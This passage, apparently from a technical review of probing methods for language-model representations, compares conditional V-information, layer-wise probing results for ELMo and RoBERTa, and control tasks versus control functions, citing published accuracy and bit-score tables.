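Suppose Y has a variance of 4, and R² rises from 0.50 with B alone to 0.65 when the probe also has φ. The mean squared error falls from 2.0 to 1.4, so φ adds 0.6 nats, or 0.87 bits. If Y were measured in centimetres instead of metres and the bell curve kept its variance of one half, the variance of Y and the information φ adds would both be 10,000 times larger. The gain in R² would still be 0.15, which is a good reason to report the result that way. Garg also divides this gain by the largest one that the full input would allow.

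*When Does Text Inform?* (Andrews and Mengaldo, 2026) uses the same form to measure whether written notes help to forecast a signal. The artificial signal is a sine wave interrupted by flat stretches, and each note is correct, incorrect or irrelevant. The baseline is the signal's recent values, and φ is a vector for the note. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Correct notes produced the largest gain in R². Incorrect notes produced a larger gain than irrelevant ones because most of them stated the opposite of what would happen, and a probe can learn to reverse them. A high score therefore shows only that φ helps to predict Y, which it can do even when its source is reliably wrong.

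Almudévar and Ortega apply the Gaussian probe to whole representations to measure how well one representation, Z₁, predicts another, Z₂. They start with I_V(X→Z₂|Z₁), the information that the network's input X adds about Z₂ once the probe has Z₁. They then drop the term H_V(Z₂|X,Z₁), arguing that X determines Z₂ and so leaves no uncertainty about it. The remaining term is proportional to the squared error in predicting Z₂ from Z₁, which they convert into an R². Dropping the term is valid if V can compute Z₂ from X, which a linear family generally cannot do. In that case, the R² is still a useful measure of similarity, but it no longer follows exactly from the conditional V-information.

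The R² form also depends on the fixed variance. If training can adjust the width of the bell curve as well, using one width for all inputs, the best variance equals the mean squared error and the measure becomes

I_V(φ→Y|B) = ½ ln[(1 − R²(B)) / (1 − R²(B,φ))]

This equals Shannon's conditional mutual information when Y, B and φ are jointly normal and V contains the linear functions. In the numerical example, φ now adds 0.18 nats, or 0.26 bits. A rise in R² from 0.80 to 0.95 would add 1 bit, although R² rises by 0.15 in both cases. The two improvements have the same value when the variance is fixed, but when it is adjustable, the value depends on what fraction of the remaining error φ removes.

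## What conditioning changed in the layer-by-layer results

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers who probed language models layer by layer concluded that grammatical information is easiest to find in the early or middle layers and harder to find towards the top. Most of them scored each layer by itself, so the decline could have occurred because the upper layers contain less contextual information, or only because it is harder to identify the word from its vector there. Hewitt and colleagues gave the probes access to layer zero as well, so the probes no longer had to recover the word from the layer being tested. For part of speech, most of the decline then disappeared.

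### The earlier picture

The language model ELMo computes its layer zero from each word's spelling. The two contextual layers above it are LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, and ELMo runs them in both directions. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced ELMo, reports that the lower contextual layer represents syntax better and the higher one represents meaning better.

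Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of network. They compared a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network, all trained on the same text, and put a linear probe on every layer. Part-of-speech accuracies ranged from 97.2 to 97.4% and peaked at the LSTM's first layer, the transformer's second and the convolutional network's third. The best layers for phrase structure were at the same depth or higher, and those for matching pronouns to nouns were near the top. Peters and colleagues concluded that the topmost layers specialise in predicting words, the task the networks were trained on.

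The most detailed scores come from Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, who ran linear probes on every layer of six models. In ELMo, the first contextual layer was consistently the most useful, while in transformers the best layer varied with the task and was usually near the middle. In BERT, accuracy on parts of speech and supertags rose steeply from layer zero, levelled off and then fell. The fall was much larger in the 24-layer version than in the 12-layer one.

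| Model and property | Layer zero | Best layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, part of speech | 86.8% | 95.2% (layer 8) | 93.9% |
| BERT-large, part of speech | 86.8% | 95.8% (layer 15) | 90.8% |
| BERT-base, supertags | 71.5% | 93.7% (layer 8) | 92.2% |
| BERT-large, supertags | 71.1% | 94.3% (layer 16) | 87.7% |

Liu and colleagues suggested that the more information a layer stores for the training task, the less room it has for generally useful information, because its vectors have a fixed size. To test this, they measured how well each layer of three ELMo-style models predicted neighbouring words. In the LSTMs, higher layers predicted words better but did worse on the probing tasks. The transformer's top layer also predicted words best, but its middle layers showed no steady trend.

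Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used a different method on BERT-large. They gave a probe a weighted sum of all layers from zero up to a chosen one, then measured how much its score rose when they added the next layer. On average, the gains came earliest for part of speech, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language-processing software performed these steps in roughly the same order. The order could differ for individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place, and changed the label to an organisation only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

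This cumulative method is close to conditional probing because the probe can still use the lower layers, so a layer is not penalized for dropping information they contain. Tenney and colleagues also excluded from their averages anything a probe could predict from layer zero alone, including 89% of part-of-speech tags. However, the baseline grows with each layer. If a tag is already predictable by layer 5, layer 20 adds nothing to the score for that tag, whether or not it still has the information. The method therefore shows where information first becomes available, but not how long later layers keep it.

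*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, described "a wide consensus" that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle layers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang had already questioned how to interpret comparisons between layers. Their linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% from its second. They suggested that this might simply be because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

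### The 2021 experiments

Hewitt and colleagues took up that question with ELMo and RoBERTa-base. They probed for five properties, all in English:

- universal part-of-speech tags, the 17 coarse categories
- English part-of-speech tags, a finer set specific to the language
- dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object
- named entities, such as people and organisations
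- the sentiment of a whole sentence, positive or negative, from a dataset known as SST-2

The text for the four word-level properties came from OntoNotes, a large annotated collection. OntoNotes marks phrase structure, so Hewitt and colleagues used a program to convert it to dependency annotation. Every probe was an affine map followed by a softmax, and the baseline was always layer zero. All scores are for development sets, the text researchers normally use to check a model while they work on it.

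The published results include the log loss of two probes for each layer of RoBERTa, one on that layer alone and one on that layer joined to layer zero. Each score is the loss of a probe on the baseline, layer zero, minus one of these losses. For the conditional score, the baseline probe receives two copies of layer zero.

### ELMo

With only two contextual layers, ELMo provides the simplest comparison. All scores are in bits.

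| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The baselined scores reproduce the earlier finding that layer 1 is better for syntax. Conditioning narrows its lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits for universal tags, from 0.04 to 0.01 for English tags and from 0.18 to 0.13 for dependency labels. Because layer 1 stays ahead, Hewitt and Liang's suggestion explains only part of the difference between the layers. It explains less than a third of the gap in dependency labels and perhaps half or more of the gap in part of speech, though the part-of-speech gaps are rough because the scores have only two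 decimal places.

ELMo's training objective may explain why its upper layer would make a word harder to recognise. As Peters and colleagues describe, such a model uses the top-layer vector at each position to predict the next word when reading forwards and the previous word when reading backwards. The vector for "record" therefore has to help predict the words on either side of it, and training does little to keep "record" itself identifiable beyond what those predictions require.

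### Part of speech in RoBERTa

RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers show the effect more clearly. In the table for universal tags, "added by layer zero" is the drop in log loss when a probe on a given layer also receives layer zero. It estimates I_V(B→Y|φ), the difference between the conditional and baselined scores.

| Layer | Baselined score (bits) | Conditional score (bits) | Added by layer zero (bits) | Accuracy, layer alone | Accuracy, with layer zero |
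|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.004 | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.004 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 0.218 | 0.225 | 0.008 | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.008 | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.009 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| 6 | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.012 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.021 | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| 9 | 0.205 | 0.226 | 0.022 | 97.4% | 97.7% |
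| 10 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.028 | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| 11 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.043 | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 96.9% | 97.5% |

The baselined score peaks at 0.219 bits at layer 4 and falls by a fifth to 0.175 at layer 12. Over the same layers, the conditional score falls only from 0.226 to 0.219. The amount that layer zero adds grows from 0.008 to 0.045 bits, which accounts for 0.037 of the 0.044-bit fall in the baselined score.

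Conditioning also flattens the curve. The conditional score reaches 0.220 bits at layer 2 and stays between 0.224 and 0.227 from layer 3 to layer 11. So a linear probe can extract almost all of the contextual information about part of speech within two or three layers, and can still extract it near the top of the network. English tags show the same pattern. From layer 4 to layer 12, their baselined score falls from 0.212 to 0.162 bits, while their conditional score falls only from 0.219 to 0.213.

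These differences are small when measured in accuracy. In a thousand words, the probe on layer 4 alone makes 24 mistakes and the probe on layer 12 alone makes 31. With layer zero added, they make 23 and 25. So in this model, the fading that earlier researchers had tried to explain amounts to about seven words in a thousand, and conditioning removes about five of them. Log loss changes more than accuracy does. At layer 12, adding layer zero cuts the loss by 28%, from 0.161 to 0.116 bits, but raises accuracy by only 0.6 points.

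### Dependency labels, names and sentiment

For the three remaining properties, each cell gives the baselined score and then the conditional score, in bits.

| Layer | Dependency labels | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.641 / 0.703 | 0.175 / 0.181 | −0.002 / 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.792 / 0.820 | 0.203 / 0.207 | 0.013 / 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.833 / 0.857 | 0.219 / 0.222 | 0.069 / 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.841 / 0.873 | 0.224 / 0.227 | 0.098 / 0.090 |
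| 5 | 0.836 / 0.864 | 0.224 / 0.228 | 0.154 / 0.165 |
| 6 | 0.823 / 0.853 | 0.224 / 0.226 | 0.159 / 0.155 |
| 7 | 0.828 / 0.857 | 0.221 / 0.225 | 0.181 / 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.835 / 0.868 | 0.223 / 0.220 | 0.176 / 0.177 |
| 9 | 0.815 / 0.852 | 0.218 / 0.224 | 0.149 / 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.791 / 0.830 | 0.214 / 0.214 | 0.135 / 0.135 |
| 11 | 0.763 / 0.812 | 0.207 / 0.216 | 0.116 / 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.722 / 0.784 | 0.200 / 0.206 | 0.060 / 0.076 |

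Dependency labels depend far more on context than parts of speech do. A linear probe gets 66.9% of them right from layer zero alone, compared with 86.7% from layer 4. From layer 4 to layer 12, the baselined score falls from 0.841 to 0.722 bits and the conditional score from 0.873 to 0.784. Conditioning thus removes about a quarter of the decline, compared with more than four fifths for universal tags. It barely changes the decline in accuracy, which is 2.0 points for the layers alone (86.7 to 84.7%) and 1.8 points with layer zero added (87.4 to 85.6%). Most of the late decline must therefore be a loss of information that layer zero cannot supply, at least to a linear probe.

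The amount layer zero adds also changes differently across layers for this property. It is 0.064 bits at layer 1, falls to 0.026 at layer 3 and rises back to 0.064 at layer 12. Distance from the input cannot fully explain this, since adding the original vector helps as much after one layer of processing as after twelve.

Conditioning barely changes the trend for named entities. From layer 4 to layer 12, the baselined score falls by 0.024 bits and the conditional score by 0.021. F1, the usual measure for this task, combines the share of names the probe finds with the share of its answers that are correct. It drops from 76.3% to 73.5% for the layers alone and from 76.7% to 74.3% with layer zero added.

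Sentiment has the sharpest peak of the five properties, and conditioning doesn't move it. Both scores are close to zero at layer 1, highest at layer 7 and much lower at layer 12. A probe on layer zero already classifies 80.8% of sentences correctly, presumably because words such as "dull" and "wonderful" often indicate sentiment without any context. Layer 7 alone reaches 87.7% and layer 12 alone 84.3%. Adding layer zero raises layer 12 only to 84.7%, so easier access to the words closes very little of the gap with layer 7.

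In a few cells, such as named entities at layer 8, the conditional score is lower than the baselined one. This is estimation error, so differences of a few thousandths of a bit mean little.

Hewitt and colleagues write in their introduction that conditioning leaves the trends unchanged for every property except part of speech, but in their results section they write that it lessens the difference between layers for dependency labels. The scores fit the results section better. They clearly support the abstract's broader claim, that "properties like part-of-speech" are accessible deeper in the network than researchers had thought, only for the two sets of part-of-speech tags.

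### What the late layers keep

The part-of-speech results suggest that RoBERTa's late layers help a linear probe about as much as the middle layers do with words whose tag depends on context, such as "record". They help less with information available from the word alone, such as the fact that "table" is nearly always a noun. A probe on layer 12 alone has to get both kinds of information from one vector, and it does worse than a probe on a middle layer even though layer 12 keeps almost all of the contextual information.

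This partly revises the trade-off that Liu and colleagues proposed. The part-of-speech information that becomes harder to access in the upper layers is mostly information that the input vector already contained. A tagger that uses the upper layers could regain easy access to it by taking the input vector as well.

A more flexible probe might still recover the word's identity from layer 12. The similar conditional scores also don't show whether layers 4 and 12 resolve the same ambiguous words. Testing that would require including layer 4 in the baseline for layer 12, which Hewitt and colleagues did not do.

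The 2021 results leave the order in which Tenney and colleagues found properties emerging largely unchanged, because they mainly concern what happens to information in the layers after it first becomes available. Tenney and colleagues' method locates the layers where it first appears.

### Newer and larger models

Later work has mostly repeated the older description, in which syntax is strongest in the middle layers. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, with a cut-off of July 2025. Among the 56 probing-based studies that reported where syntactic information was strongest, the middle layers were the most common answer. Graichen and colleagues add that these studies usually describe the encoding of syntax in the middle layers as "stronger, rather than exclusive", which is compatible with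 a plateau that extends to the top layer. They also note that studies draw the boundary between "middle" and "upper" layers differently, and that 58% of the results in their database come from BERT and its variants.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) refers to an "emergent consensus" that large language models also process syntax before meaning, and partly confirms it with geometric methods. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, still cite the progression from surface features to syntax to meaning as background knowledge about BERT.

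The best evidence from newer models on why late layers do worse comes from Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. They probed 25 models, from BERT-base to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for each word's lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as plural or past tense). In English, linear probes identified inflection with roughly 90 to 100% accuracy at every depth. Accuracy on the lexeme started between 80 and 100% and declined towards the top layers. Of the six languages tested, Turkish had the steepest decline, from 95 to 25%.

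In these results, grammatical information stays readable as the word's identity becomes harder to recover, which would make a baselined score fall while a conditional score held steady. Li and Subramani caution that there are far more lexemes than inflections and that rare words cause many of the errors, so part of the accuracy gap between the two may arise because lexemes are harder to predict. But the task is equally difficult at every layer, so difficulty alone would not make accuracy fall with depth. Their results support the explanation but don't test it directly, because they studied inflection rather than part of speech and did not condition on layer zero.

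They also found that lexeme accuracy declined most steeply in encoder-only models, the group that includes RoBERTa, and more gently in large decoder-only models such as Llama. If the same is true for part of speech, conditioning should change the layer-by-layer results less in today's large models than it did in RoBERTa.

No one appears to have published a test of that prediction or a replication of the 2021 layer comparison on a newer model. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) measured V-information in each layer of LLaMA 2, because accuracy barely differed between layers, but it probed for knowledge supplied in the prompt, not for grammar. When Garg restated the finding in October 2026, the evidence still came from the original two models, ELMo and RoBERTa. The decline of probing may be one reason for the lack of newer evidence. Graichen and colleagues report that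 its share of research on syntax has shrunk substantially in recent years.

BERT-large, an older model, would be a more demanding test. Liu and colleagues found that its part-of-speech accuracy drops five points from its best layer to its top one, about seven times the drop in RoBERTa-base. If conditioning on layer zero restored most of those five points, the explanation would apply to a decline large enough to matter in practice. If it restored only one or two, BERT-large's top layers would have lost contextual information as well.

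## Comparison with control tasks and control functions

Hewitt and Liang's experiments with control tasks led them to suspect that a layer can score lower merely because words are harder to identify from it. A control task is a made-up labelling task that a probe can learn only by memorising a label for each word type. A year later, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which alter the representation instead of the labels. Control tasks, control functions and conditional probing measure different quantities and can rank the same layers differently, though researchers often mention them together as ways to put a probe's score in context.

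### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang built their part-of-speech control task from the Penn Treebank, a standard English corpus with 45 tags. For each word type, they drew one tag at random, in proportion to the tags' real frequencies, and gave it to every occurrence of that type. For example, "record" might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it appears.

The researcher invents these labels after the network is trained, so the network cannot have learned them. A probe can still learn them if the word type can be recovered from the vector and the probe has the capacity to store a label for each type. On types that never occur in its training text, the probe can do no better than chance. Its highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose type occurs in that text, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

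Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
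| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. This larger probe can memorise a lot, so its small lead on the real tags is poor evidence that the layer being probed encodes part of speech non-linearly. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. For the 1,000-unit probe, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 with dropout.

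Hewitt and Liang also made a control task for dependency edges, where the probe must pick out the word on which each word depends. In the control version, every occurrence of a word type attaches in the same way, either to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real edges, compared with 89.0% for a simpler bilinear probe, but it also found 93.0% of the control edges, so its selectivity was −0.7 points. They still allowed that researchers might accept lower selectivity to get some information about syntactic trees that the simpler probe seemed unable to extract.

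### The ELMo puzzle

The same measurements on ELMo's second layer gave a result that accuracy alone would not have shown. Hewitt and Liang also included a baseline that passes ELMo's trained layer zero through an untrained LSTM with random weights. Its vectors therefore include information from neighbouring words, but the way the LSTM combines that information is not learned.

| Vectors | Real tags, linear probe | Control labels, linear probe | Selectivity, linear probe | Selectivity, hidden-layer probe |
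|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead on accuracy, but layer 2 is 5.4 points ahead on selectivity. Layer 2's lead comes entirely from the control labels, on which its probe does 6.0 points worse. So word types are harder to memorise from layer 2. This fits Hewitt and Liang's word-identity explanation, but the selectivity figures do not directly measure what either layer adds about part of speech. In his blog post on the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt concedes that the result does not confirm the explanation and "merely reopens the question".

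The pattern also has an exception. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 for all probes and both tasks, but in their table the bilinear probe for dependency edges has a selectivity of 6.7 points on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

Selectivity was more useful for the comparison with the untrained network, where accuracy alone might suggest that ELMo's second layer encodes almost nothing about part of speech. Layer 2 scores 96.6% to the untrained network's 96.3% with a linear probe, and 97.0% to 97.1% with a hidden-layer probe. But a linear probe is 10.5 points less accurate at memorising word types from layer 2 than from the untrained network. Since it reaches similar accuracy on real tags with less help from word identity, it must be using something that ELMo learned. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that a probe relies on word identity in the real task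 to the extent that it can memorise types in the control task.

Hewitt and colleagues later presented conditional probing as a "direct solution" to the problem of comparing layers. On ELMo, layer 1 still leads for part of speech after conditioning, though by less, so the result does not confirm the ranking by selectivity.

### Changing the labels or changing the inputs

A control task keeps the probe's input and replaces the labels, whereas conditional probing keeps the real labels and changes the input. The control task's score depends on how easily the probe can read word types from the layer and attach arbitrary labels to them. So selectivity can fall when a layer makes words easier to recognise, even if its contextual information is unchanged. The conditional score should hardly change in that case, because the probe already has the word from the baseline.

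The three-word language used earlier illustrates the difference. Its baseline B identifies the word type, and its representation φ is a flag that is 1 only when "record" is a verb. Suppose the control task happens to label "table" a verb and "sleep" and "record" nouns.

| Input | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 92% | 100% | −8 |
| φ | 67% | 67% | 0 |

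None of the other possible draws gives φ a positive selectivity either. Yet φ supplies the tag that B cannot predict, and its conditional score is +8 points of accuracy. Selectivity does not measure this contribution because it never combines the two inputs. The example also shows that a probe with perfect access to the word type does better on the control labels than on the real ones, because the control task has no ambiguous words.

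### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues first object that control tasks lack ambiguity. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives each word type only one label. Because the labels are also chosen at random, the task looks nothing like language. They point out that the best solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which returns the label each type had in the training text and the most frequent label for any type that did not occur there.

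Their second complaint is that choosing the most selective probe favours one that is bad at memorising, even though people who know a language have memorised much of it, starting with its words. They also reject Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that encodes linguistic structure and a probe that has merely learned the task. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property, a better probe always gives a tighter estimate, so researchers should use the best probe available.

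Hewitt and Liang found that the hidden-layer probe often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural ones. They suspected that the probe was flexible enough to combine separate markers of plurality and proper nouns that the network itself had not combined. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the hidden-layer probe is more accurate overall, so a simpler probe misleads more often.

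Defenders of control tasks have a good answer to the first complaint. A control task is meant to measure memorisation, not to resemble language, so it is an advantage that a pure memoriser solves it best. Its labels must also be consistent within each word type, because no probe could predict labels on new text if they were drawn afresh for each token. On the second complaint, defenders accept that speakers memorise words, but they are concerned with where the memorised facts are stored. If a probe learns from its training labels that "table" is a noun, that fact is stored in the probe's weights and is little evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang also never proposed maximising selectivity alone. They looked for probes with both high selectivity and high accuracy on the linguistic task.

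Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the choice that Pimentel and colleagues called false. They split a probe's expected log loss into three terms:

loss = H(Y) − I(φ;Y) + KL

The KL term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. Loss can therefore be low because the representation is informative or because the probe fits well. This distinction helps when comparing two probes or two layers, because a difference in loss may come from either term. But KL is never negative, so a good fit cannot bring the loss below H(Y) − I(φ;Y). Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right on the narrower point that, with unlimited test text, a low loss guarantees that the representation has a good deal of mutual information with the property.

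V-information avoids much of the argument because it partly measures how well a representation suits the chosen probe family. The results still depend on what the probes can memorise about word types, which is a reason to condition on the word.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs controls and proposed one that acts on the representation. A control function c takes the vector φ and strips it down to something simpler. Their main examples first recover the word type from the contextual vector, which is possible in principle if every vector is unique, and then look up a fixed vector for that type. The amount of information lost in the process is the gain:

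gain = I(φ;Y) − I(c(φ);Y)

Since c(φ) is a function of φ, the gain equals the conditional mutual information I(φ;Y|c(φ)) and cannot be negative. In theory, this is the Shannon counterpart of the conditional score.

In practice, no one can compute it exactly. Pimentel and colleagues trained one probe on the contextual vector and another on the fixed vector, then subtracted their losses, which is the procedure of baselined probing. Each loss exceeds the true entropy by its own KL term, so

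estimated gain = true gain + KL for c(φ) − KL for φ

If the probe on φ fits worse than the probe on c(φ) by more than the true gain, the estimated gain is negative. This happened for part of speech in several of the eleven languages. Two kinds of fixed vector served as the control: a fastText vector, and a vector for each word type that the probe learns from scratch during training.

| Language | Gain over fastText (bits) | Gain over vectors learned from scratch (bits) |
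|---|---|---|
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set, and write that they have no remedy. The right-hand column shows the problem more clearly. As long as fastText gives different words different vectors, both controls identify the word type and contain the same Shannon information, so the true gain must be the same for both. The Turkish estimates differ by 0.65 bits, and nearly all of that difference must reflect how easily a probe can learn from each kind of vector. FastText builds its vectors from pieces of words and was trained on a large amount of text, while vectors learned from scratch are useless for any word outside the probe's training set.

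For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages, from 0.05 bits in Turkish to 0.55 in English.

A joined probe would measure how much each vector adds to the other in Turkish. For the best probes in a fixed family, neither amount can be negative. If the Turkish losses are close to those of the best probes, fastText's vector must add at least 0.13 bits to BERT's, and BERT's may well add something to fastText's too.

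The gain also differs in what it describes. With perfect probes and no loss of information in the network, the gain equals I(X;Y|W), the information that the whole sentence X adds about the property once the word type W is known, so it would be the same for every network that preserves its input. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that a perfect probe provides insight into the language but not into the representation. They recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously, and say that no one had tried to do so, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues' theory.

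### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that selectivity and gain are equivalent as ways of choosing a probe, once both use log loss. Their argument starts from the difference between the loss on control labels C and the loss on real labels:

[H(C|φ) + KL for C] − [H(Y|φ) + KL for Y]

They assume that C is independent of φ, so H(C|φ) equals H(C), a constant, and the difference tracks I(φ;Y) with an error of two KL terms and a constant. The error of the estimated gain also consists of two KL terms, which they argue differ from the first pair only by irrelevant quantities.

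The independence assumption does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They draw the labels at random, but the probe is trained and scored on a single draw, in which the label is a fixed function of the word type. A vector that identifies the word type therefore determines the label, so H(C|φ) is close to zero, whereas under independence it would equal H(C). The difference then reduces to the two KL terms minus H(Y|φ), and it mostly reflects how well the probe can memorise. Their results also rule out independence, because a linear probe could not have predicted 71.2% of the control labels correctly from vectors unrelated to those labels.

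The experiments do not support the claim that selectivity and gain are equivalent. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes for part of speech on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 settings and ranked the settings by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. In their abstract, they write that the two criteria "highly agree". Their evidence is that these correlations are about as high as those between the accuracy and log-loss versions of the same criterion, but those are also weak, at 0.06 to 0.18. From both criteria, they draw the practical advice to prefer smaller probes in general and a small penalty on large weights. This advice is sensible and does not depend on the equivalence.

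### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Control accuracy depends on more than the probe, although some researchers have treated it as a property of the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed this in *Probing via Prompting*. They probed GPT-2 without a separate classifier by putting the sentence and the word in question into the model's input, training a short sequence of vectors to go in front of them, and taking the model's next-word prediction as the label. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained model and on a copy with all its weights reset at random.

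| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control labels, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control labels, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Hidden-layer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the random model, prompting barely beats always guessing the most frequent tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn the least by itself. On the trained model, it has the highest control accuracy and therefore the lowest selectivity, 19.80 points. Li and colleagues resolved the conflict between these results by noting that control accuracy dropped sharply for all three methods when they switched to the random model. A probe can memorise labels for word types only as well as the representation lets it tell the types apart.

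This would not have surprised Hewitt and Liang, whose comparison of ELMo's layers relied on the same dependence. However, their untrained network was easier to memorise from than trained ELMo, while Li and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-2. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained layer zero and randomised only the LSTM, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything, including the input word vectors. Since "untrained baseline" can refer to either control, a paper that uses one should state which weights it reset.

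*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies description-length probing to the same kind of control task and argues that this method makes it unnecessary to tune probes for selectivity.

### Control tasks in recent work

Control tasks remain in common use, and the name now covers several different procedures. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) follows the original procedure, assigning each word one of 17 labels, to check that a probe on large language models is not too flexible. Barez and colleagues describe a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without requiring that each word type keep its label. They add that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the property. The ELMo results are a reason to be cautious about that interpretation when comparing layers.

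Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. They probed seven models for part of speech in six languages and reported selectivity at each layer. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones, levelled off in the deeper ones and dipped slightly at the end. They took this to confirm that deeper layers encode syntax better. But selectivity would also rise with depth if word types became harder to memorise, as they do between ELMo's two layers. Distinguishing these explanations would require either the two accuracies shown separately or a conditional score.

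Comparisons between languages have a similar problem. Selectivity at the best layer ranged from −0.82 points for Igbo in one model to 43.13 for isiXhosa in another. IsiXhosa expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so many of its test words probably never occur in the training text. A probe can't memorise labels for those words, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity regardless of what the model has learned. Aduah and Meyer also found that control tasks don't suit sentence-level labels or multi-word names, and used networks with random weights for those. Conditional probing doesn't have this restriction, and Hewitt and colleagues applied it to both sentiment and named entities.

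In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), probes predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and the training and test sets share no word or token types. The paper argues that a control task would be pointless there, since a memorised label does not help with a new word. This is correct, but a baseline is still needed. The input vectors may encode spelling, and probes on individual tokens were more than 90% accurate in the initial layers. Only a comparison with layer zero would show whether the later layers add anything.

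*Refit the Probe* (2026) tests networks on artificial tasks such as tracking parity. Its control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, so only position in the sequence can help predict them. Control accuracy on parity stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. Because the control labels are unlearnable by design, the control checks for flaws in the experiment, such as leaks between training and test data, and does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise. These labels come close to the independence that Zhu and Rudzicz assumed.

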